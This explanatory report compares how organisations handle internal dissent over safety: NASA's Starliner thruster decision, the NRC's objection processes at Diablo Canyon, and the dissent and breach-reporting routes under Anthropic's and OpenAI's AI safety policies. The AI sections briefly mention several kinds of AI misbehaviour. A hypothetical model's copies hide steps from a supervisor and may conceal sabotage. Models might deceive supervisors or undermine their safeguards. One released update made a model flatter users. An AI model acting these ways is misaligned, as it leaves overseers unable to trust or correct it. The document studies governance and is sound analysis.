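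The procedure therefore ends arguments as well as protecting them, and a project with thousands of decisions to make needs both. But someone with a serious doubt and too little data to file a dissent may choose the middle option because neither of the others fits. Later readers of the project's records won't be able to tell that person from the people who agreed.

### The Starliner thrusters

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. It was Starliner's first crewed flight, and NASA planned for it to last eight to 14 days. On the approach, five of the small thrusters that steer Starliner stopped working, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of the five, and Starliner docked. It would need the same group of thrusters to line up for re-entry when it brought the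 astronauts home.

Ground tests that summer suggested that heat had made a Teflon seal swell inside the thruster valves, restricting the flow of oxidiser, the chemical that burns with the fuel. Boeing was confident that the crew could return safely, but NASA's staff were divided. Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, told reporters about an informal poll at an August meeting of the board that would make a recommendation. Some members favoured a return on Starliner, some opposed it, and some could agree if they saw more data. He added that there were no formal dissenting opinions because the board had not yet recommended anything (SpaceNews, 2024).

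On 24 August senior officials held a formal review. Every NASA organisation they polled favoured bringing Starliner back empty, SpacePolicyOnline reported. These included the three technical authorities, the directors of four NASA centres and the commercial crew programme, which managed the Boeing contract. Wayne Hale, the former shuttle manager who had tried to get images of Columbia's wing, was "a little surprised that the vote was unanimous". Starliner landed without a crew in September, and Wilmore and Williams came home in March 2025 on SpaceX's Crew Dragon spacecraft.

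From outside, this looked like a success for the post-Columbia reforms. The people who had taken part described something much uglier.

### What investigators found about dissent

In February 2025, NASA appointed a team to investigate the Starliner flight, and it released the team's report of more than 300 pages a year later. The report's chapter on organisation draws on 66 interviews with people ranging from engineers to senior managers. Interviewees recalled yelling in meetings, and one described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in", according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Some also felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof before the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

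The investigators found that leaders of the crew programme and Boeing had consistently signalled that they accepted the risk and were ready to undock. This led people to think the leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and some stopped speaking, according to an extract in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026). One interviewee remembered colleagues asking, "Why bother?" The technical authorities felt that managers undervalued or ignored their views, and NASA's senior governance had to intervene before the extra analysis the authorities wanted took place.

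Overlapping roles also left staff unsure who had the authority to decide, and selective data sharing fed mistrust between NASA and Boeing, according to findings reproduced in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). Some people said their questions had been labelled "too detailed" or "out of scope", and no one had a way to make sure they were answered, as the Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* notes. Relations improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some key personnel.

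Confusion arose partly because NASA did not invoke its rule for declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during the flight. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a body of outside experts, criticised the agency for this. A declaration would have made it clearer who had the authority to decide and who was responsible for the risk. The panel has recommended that NASA make such declarations mandatory, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. A year earlier, the panel had commended NASA's handling of the flight but warned that unclear roles could leave decisions about risk to contractors, as The Spokesman-Review reported. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026.

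The interviews are people's memories of a bitter argument, collected after their side had won or lost, but they still make it hard to credit the good decision to an open culture. The independent authorities seem to have mattered more. Managers could discourage a technical authority's representatives but could not remove them from the review or cut their funding, and when managers ignored them, officials higher up made sure the analysis was done. The objectors did not need the appeal procedure because NASA never made the decision they would have appealed.

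Caution was also unusually easy for NASA, because the astronauts were safe on the station and another company's spacecraft, Crew Dragon, could collect them. Bowersox said that until about a week before the decision, he had hoped engineers would get the answers they needed to use Starliner. Without Crew Dragon, the same doubts about the thrusters might have led to a different vote. Starliner's descent did little to settle the dispute. A thruster in the crew capsule failed, leaving only one that could do its job, and the investigators wrote that losing that one too would have killed any crew aboard. But the dispute had been about a different set of thrusters, and the capsule landed safely.

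The dissent procedure may have been less useful before the launch. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which carried no crew. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator after the mission, said that investigations of those flights had often stopped before finding the cause or had accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described, which a dissent procedure does little to prevent because it starts only when someone objects. In June 2026 NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigators' findings, and the next flight, without a crew, could be as much as a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

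### The nuclear regulator's two processes

The NRC tells its employees and contractors to raise differing views promptly and without fear of reprisal. *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, a poster from its enforcement office, lists informal discussion, an open-door policy and two formal routes, the non-concurrence process and the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). The formal routes differ mainly in timing. An employee uses non-concurrence while a document is still a draft, and a DPO to challenge a position the agency has already adopted.

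Before the NRC issues a document such as an inspection report, the staff who helped to write or review it normally sign to show that they agree with it. An employee who disagrees can refuse to sign and explain why on a form. The employee's supervisor adds comments, and the manager responsible for the document replies and decides whether to change it. The manager can issue it unchanged, but the objection and the reply stay on file.

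A DPO goes to people further from the original decision. A senior official, usually the head of the office concerned, appoints a panel of three, and the dissenter can propose candidates for one seat. The panel agrees on a summary of the concerns with the dissenter, examines the evidence and writes a report. The official then decides, and the dissenter can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff member.

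| | NASA Formal Dissent | NRC non-concurrence | NRC Differing Professional Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it challenges | A decision or action | A draft document | An established agency position |
| Who considers it | The next level of management | The dissenter's supervisor and the manager responsible for the document | A panel of three, which advises a senior official |
| Who has the last word | The Administrator, if the dissenter keeps appealing | The manager who signs the document | The executive director, on appeal |
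| Record | The decision goes into the project's files | The form stays with the document's records, and the dissenter can ask for publication | The case file, which the NRC can publish after the decision if the dissenter agrees |

Of the three procedures, only the DPO brings in a panel with no management responsibility for the dispute. NASA's process sends the dispute up the same chains of command that run the project and its technical oversight, which is faster and reaches people who can act at once. A DPO panel has more time and is further removed from the dispute, but it only gives advice.

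### Michael Peck and the faults near Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck, the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the Californian coast, used both of the regulator's processes. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), gave the NRC a new study of the local geology. It concluded that three nearby faults could shake the ground significantly harder than the earthquake PG&E had used to set one of the plant's main design limits, the level of shaking at which the reactors must still be able to shut down safely.

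In his *Differing Professional Opinion*, Peck argued that the NRC's response to the study was inconsistent with the agency's own requirements and with the plant's operating licence. According to a summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, he had found no immediate or significant safety issue. He was concerned that a plant running outside its licence limits has a smaller margin for error. His dissent was therefore largely a noncompliance report (a claim that an organisation has broken its own rules), although new evidence about a hazard had prompted it.

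Peck began with a non-concurrence in 2012 and filed the DPO on 19 July 2013. According to New Times, a local newspaper, he wanted PG&E to apply for a licence amendment that took account of the Shoreline fault, the most recently discovered of the three, and to keep the plant closed in the meantime. The NRC and PG&E held that the existing licence already covered the strongest shaking the fault could produce. They relied on an earlier analysis of the Hosgri, a larger offshore fault, that used stronger shaking than the new study predicted. Peck did not think this analysis could replace the one the licence required.

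The two sides therefore agreed on much of the geology and differed over the burden of proof. Peck held that the owner had to complete the required analysis before running the reactors, while the agency held that the reactors could run because an existing analysis gave enough assurance. The panel ruled against Peck, and in September 2014 the executive director dismissed his appeal.

Peck had asked the NRC to publish his dissent. It had not done so when the Associated Press reported on the document in the summer of 2014, according to Friends of the Earth's *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm* (2014). Friends of the Earth, which campaigns against nuclear power, had obtained a copy and posted it. When the appeal failed, the NRC moved quickly to release the case file. In NRC (2014) emails, Renee Pedersen, who managed the DPO programme, urged colleagues to make sure it was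 available that day because she expected a lot of public interest.

Peck, the dissenter, judged the process more favorably than outside groups did. In *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014), Friends of the Earth accused the NRC of suppressing his dissent for more than a year and then dismissing it in private. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, argued in *Diablo Canyon* that Peck was right about the missing analysis, citing internal NRC emails. But Peck wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (2014) that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. Losing the argument did not ruin his professional standing, since California's utilities regulator later listed him among its candidates for the plant's independent safety committee.

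### What happened to people who dissented

Many of Peck's colleagues had worse experiences. In 2014 the NRC reported on a survey of staff who had filed formal objections, and Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gave the main figures:

| Reported by staff who had objected | Share |
|---|---|
| Received poor performance reviews afterwards | About 75% |
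| Felt excluded from work activities | 63% |
| Thought they had been passed over for promotion | 25% |
| Suffered verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues | 25% |
| Said their views were fully considered before a decision | 32% |

These are the dissenters' own accounts. A poor review that follows an objection is not always a punishment for it, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to respond. But the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews. The agency's enforcement office added that a belief in reprisals could have a chilling effect even where none had occurred, because people stay silent when they think others were punished for speaking up.

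The wider workforce seemed wary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* collected figures from several staff surveys. Only 15 percent of employees would be willing to raise a safety concern through a DPO, and 53 percent said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The share who said they could not report a suspected violation of the law for fear of reprisal rose every year from 2010 and reached 13 percent in 2015. The group pointed out that the NRC had intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers reported such fears. The 15 percent figure is the least clear, since many people would reasonably start with a conversation and never need a formal panel.

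Pedersen returned to the subject in a 100-page study of reprisals, which the NRC circulated internally in January 2018, the month she retired. She had managed both dissent programmes for years, so she had little reason to make them look bad. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) used the study to argue that the regulator had the kind of workplace it would not tolerate at a power plant. Whatever the true rate of retaliation, both of the agency's own inquiries, four years apart, indicate that many people who relied on the NRC's written promise of protection did not feel protected.

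### Whether the procedures absorb dissent

Critics suspect that a dissent procedure mainly lets managers keep their original decision and say that they followed the process, after the objector has spent months on paperwork. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* reports that some federal employees consider such channels a "waste of time".

There is little evidence on how often dissents change the result, which is the obvious test of these procedures. NASA's trainers said in 2007 that the agency had "numerous examples" of dissents that had led to safer missions, but the only two cases they named, Challenger and Columbia, were ones in which dissent had failed. In its surveys, the NRC asked dissenters how managers had treated them, not whether their dissents had changed the result. The NRC does publish how often staff use its channel and how it resolves their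 dissents, as The Dissenter notes, so outsiders can at least examine individual cases.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. If panels rejected nine dissents in ten, they might be protecting the agency, or the original decisions might usually have been right. The count would also omit some of a procedure's best results. A manager who expects a non-concurrence may correct the draft before anyone files one, and NASA's technical authorities are supposed to seek out disagreement and settle it without a formal dissent. Starliner's return is the clearest case here of objectors getting the caution they wanted, but it would not count as a successful dissent.

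The Diablo Canyon case only partly supports the charge that formal procedures absorb dissent. A panel examined Peck's argument, he received a decision with reasons, and the file eventually became public. The NRC would have had easier ways to bury his objection if that was all it wanted. But the plant kept running during the review, so the procedure gave the NRC little reason to hurry. The final answer took almost 14 months, and if Peck had been right, the reactors would have been operating outside their licence for all of that time.

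Starliner's managers faced the opposite pressure. The astronauts stayed on the station until NASA was satisfied about the risk, while the station used up supplies and the spacecraft occupied a docking port that NASA needed. Because waiting caused these problems, the people who wanted to proceed had to answer the doubts. Much of a dissent procedure's practical value may therefore depend on whether the disputed activity stops or continues until someone decides, a provision separate from any panels or appeals.

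## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee who thinks the company has misjudged a danger can comment on its periodic risk assessments or report that it has broken the policy. Unlike the rules at NASA and the NRC, the policy does not let a dissenter start a procedure that ends with a written answer. The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was still in force in mid-November.

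Earlier versions of the policy relied more on thresholds than the current one does. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew what many people had read as a promise to stop development if it could not keep the risks low. Supporters of the change thought the old thresholds had distorted the company's judgement, while critics thought Anthropic had broken its word.

### How a Risk Report leads to a decision

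The policy covers catastrophic risks and sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: AI that helps people with basic technical training make them, and AI that can replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The third concerns AI that people rely on so heavily that it could carry out disastrous sabotage. The fourth concerns AI that dramatically speeds up research, especially on AI itself.

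Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on these dangers. It describes the safeguards in place and explains whether the benefits of the company's models justify the remaining risk. The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks its staff for feedback, looking especially for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too.
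3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

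The Board and the Trust therefore normally hear of a decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible here, because a company could use the argument to justify almost anything a competitor was already doing. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the text.

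Sending the feedback to the Board is a strength because Anthropic's directors can read objections in the staff's own words, unlike the senior NASA officials who saw only a one-page summary of the O-ring damage. But nobody has to answer those objections or tell the person who raised them whether they made any difference.

Timing would also be a problem for Ruth, the researcher in the invented case, whose lab plans to release its model on Friday. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. If a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but the policy sets out the feedback procedure only for the regular reports. Ruth's quickest option before Friday would be to persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant releases.

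Since July 2026, fewer employees have been entitled to read the full report. Anthropic used to promise the unredacted version to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest of the regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. The company explained that some information is so sensitive that it needs tighter control, especially as the workforce grows, but acknowledged that this information may be material to the risk assessment. The policy does not specify which employees should receive the unredacted version, although Anthropic relies on them to object if it redacts too much from the public one.

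### Reporting a breach of the policy

Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names, and can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, keep a record and protect the reporter from retaliation. It updates the Board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not, and promptly notifies the Board of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

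A separate document contains the detailed rules. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Anthropic uses an outside service, NAVEX, for anonymous reports, and research partners also seem able to use the channel. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a revised version in its online policy change log. The revision added reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. Anthropic's promise to investigate applies to reports, so an informal inquiry does not start an investigation by itself.

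That distinction should help people with a half-formed worry. Martin and colleagues recommended a similar separation for hospitals. But an informal inquiry may never appear in the quarterly updates to the Board.

The channel covers breaches of the policy but not gaps in it. AIWI notes that Anthropic says the document is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Separate internal policies cover other misconduct, and the law provides some further channels.

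The August Risk Report disclosed that filters blocking help with biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An employee who noticed this could have filed a noncompliance report, since such filters are among the protections Anthropic promises to maintain. Ruth would have no breach to report, because her lab has followed its rules.

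It can be hard to tell a breach from a gap, because Anthropic also promises to be candid in its Risk Reports and to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. If Ruth reported that the company had not made that effort, the investigator would have to judge how much effort was enough, which is much harder than checking whether a filter was on. The yearly outside review of compliance would not settle the question either, since it covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes".

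### How a novel risk could get a hearing

Each Risk Report must explain how Anthropic chose the dangers it assessed. It must cover at least the threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause harm) behind the four thresholds, as well as anything else material to the analysis. The drafters can therefore add a new hazard without waiting for the Board to amend the policy.

The chapter on misaligned AI in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". An employee who knows of a danger missing from the chapter can challenge that claim directly. Ruth's concern would fit here, because copies of a model that hide their steps from a supervisor might be able to hide sabotage.

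Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that the February rewrite dropped nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations without giving a reason in the policy. None of the four current thresholds covers AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks. Someone who saw a catastrophic danger from such attacks would first have to convince the drafters that it belonged in the report.

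Outside reviewers could also examine Ruth's objection. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Ruth could submit her objection as feedback, and the Trust could read it and ask an outside expert to investigate, even if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagreed with her. But the trustees would have to pick out her objection from all the others, and the review could easily come after the release.

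Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The promise protects people who speak out after internal routes have failed, but it does not oblige anyone at the company to respond.

### From fixed thresholds to argued assessments

The first version of the policy, in 2023, linked capability levels to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. The Board approves all changes, and the company publishes them.

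| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets capability levels and the safeguards for each |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces tests specified in advance with an argued case that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold and splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
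| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; introduces Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and confirms that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Trust its powers over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
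| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again and limits access to unredacted reports |

The move away from fixed tests began well before version 3.0. Anthropic explained in 2024 that tests chosen in advance might miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its best tests also changed too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand. An argued case can use evidence that no test covers, including examples like Ruth's. But someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and an objector can no longer simply point to a failed test.

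When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reported how well it had followed the original policy. It had found four shortfalls:

- It completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
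- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It extended the deadline to six months and dropped the numerical margin, which it said its methods could not measure with confidence. A three-day delay is trivial, and a margin that can't be measured is of no use. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a weak test can make a model look safely below a threshold when it is not. It also seems a little too convenient that Anthropic missed some of its requirements and then loosened two of them, although it did disclose the shortfalls itself.

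Under version 2.2 of the policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, called AI R&D-4. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for models this capable.

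Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a single, much higher one. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic no longer commits to the detailed case it would once have required.

### The dispute over version 3.0

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

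The company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act, but they had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels alone. A report from RAND, a research institute, described the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

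Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought every leading developer should do. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world might become less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds.

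Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy and had argued for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that under the old text, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. He thought this would badly damage the company and bring little public benefit, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. But he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

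Karnofsky was defending his own work, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. But his admission that the people assessing the risks felt pressure to find them low is more believable because it was unflattering.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the new version, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. They came to see it more favourably because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public, whereas a report that admits a high risk and defends the release anyway probably would not. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses its own redactions. They suggested, among other things, requiring the Board to approve the release of any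 model above a certain level of capability.

Other critics objected that Anthropic was changing a promise people had relied on. Some recalled employees telling them repeatedly that the policy bound the company, and said that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky accepted that this impression had been easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had always allowed for competitors who did not follow similar rules. According to Williams and Freund, this escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, and Anthropic later broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

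The critics have a good point that the promise was part of the truce inside the company between cautious employees and the product teams. The cautious employees may have objected less to earlier releases because they relied on it. A careful reader could have found the escape clause, but most people learn what a rule means from their colleagues, and Anthropic did not correct what employees were telling each other.

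### Leverage for dissenters, or strained readings

The old thresholds changed what Anthropic built. Karnofsky believes its models resist jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) better than they would have without the policy, at least for the most dangerous uses. Improving these defenses required work from many departments with other priorities. Because the company had publicly declared the goal, anyone who put it at risk met opposition and could expect the matter to go to more senior people. This is close to the leverage a dissenter needs, but in Karnofsky's example the leadership already supported the goal.

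The security standard was more ambiguous. Some employees believed that ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect its models from theft even by sophisticated staff with authorised access, while others thought it set a lower bar. Anthropic settled the question in May 2025 by excluding such insiders in version 2.2, and it activated the standard the same month. The company reasoned that only a few employees might be capable of such a theft and that the main dangers did not depend on it. That may well be right, but anyone who held the stricter view lost the argument because Anthropic amended the requirement just as it came into use, much as Chevron's refinery had lowered the alert level for its corroding pipe.

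Anthropic seems to have treated doubt differently depending on how disruptive the precautions would be. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, as Karnofsky acknowledged, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Someone who wanted those safeguards needed only to show serious doubt. For AI R&D-4, which required a written case, Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but wrote a report anyway. Crossing the highest thresholds could have meant a pause lasting years, and Karnofsky felt pressure to find that the models fell short of them.

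Hard thresholds can therefore help a dissenter when the company can manage the required response, but they can also invite strained readings when crossing one would threaten the business. Version 3.0 eases that pressure by removing the consequence most damaging to the business, but a dissenter now gains less by proving that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to provide enough incentive to meet the new goals. These incentives should work best for goals that the executives still want to reach.

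### The AI research threshold in autumn 2026

Anthropic soon faced a close call under the new approach. A model meets the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has ever seen without such help. For this second test, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

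Yearly gains in AI multiply, so doubling the rate of progress means squaring a year's gain. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

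In the public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its main estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two.

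METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had access to the private report and calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026) read METR's public findings alongside the policy and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

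On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

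The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once crossing a threshold no longer meant a pause, because the company did not wait for proof from a finished model. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had legal reasons to warn investors about known risks. The August report is less encouraging, since Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than its private analysis supported.

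Outsiders still cannot check the judgement fully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of this earlier review, which covered the chapter on misaligned AI. Anthropic redacted nothing from it, and the reviewers expected different terms in future.

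The policy's own rules for external review are stricter about independence and bar reviewers only from disclosing confidential information. But Anthropic must hold such a review only if the Trust requests one, or if a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the AI research threshold. Because the November declaration was based on expected models, it is unclear whether any existing model meets the second condition.

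Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development and systematic checks on how its models behave, but it does not by itself require a pause. The company nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company's measures as voluntary. No employee could have used the policy to insist on such a pause, although Anthropic's chief executive could order one.

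## OpenAI: two decisions settled by a written criterion

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on a release, normally after hearing from an internal advisory group. The framework that sets out this process covers only very large harms, such as the deaths of thousands of people. Two of OpenAI's best-documented internal disagreements concerned smaller harms and were settled under other rules. In April 2025 the company released an update that made its model flatter users, although some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. That June it decided not to tell the police about a user who had described gun violence to ChatGPT, and the user killed eight people the following February.

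### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability in AI models: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the upper one, Critical, also needs them during development.

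OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement is a problem for anyone worried about a novel risk, because nobody may yet know how to measure it. OpenAI also keeps a second list, of dangers that need more research. It includes the danger that a model might deceive its supervisors or otherwise undermine its safeguards, which would cover Ruth's concern about the progress reports. If her model had already reached a threshold for another danger, OpenAI's plan would require safeguards that worked despite the behaviour she had found.

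Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research, including work by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards. It then recommends release, further testing or stronger protection.

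| Body | Who belongs to it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff whom management appoints for one-year terms, with a chair whom management also appoints | Reviews the evidence and makes recommendations |
| Management | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Makes all final decisions, with or without the group |
| Safety and Security Committee | Members of the board | Reviews decisions and can demand reports; the board can reverse a decision |

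The framework does not allow the group to "filibuster", so the group cannot block a release indefinitely by never finishing its review. But this rule leaves the group weaker than NASA's technical authorities, whom project managers could not remove from the Starliner review. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

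On paper, the board is further from commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing it. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. But the framework does not require the board to approve releases, so this duty affects a release only if the directors choose to review it.

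OpenAI records the reports that the advisory group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. If a release went ahead against the group's advice, employees could therefore learn that management had overruled the group. The framework does not require management to explain such a decision to staff, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. It also gives employees no right to present their own evidence to the group. They can report violations, or concerns about how OpenAI applies the framework, under the company's Raising Concerns Policy.

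The 2025 revision attracted attention for a clause about competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI must judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Management could still make that judgement about risk without the board's approval, whereas Anthropic requires board approval when a similar argument plays a major role in a decision.

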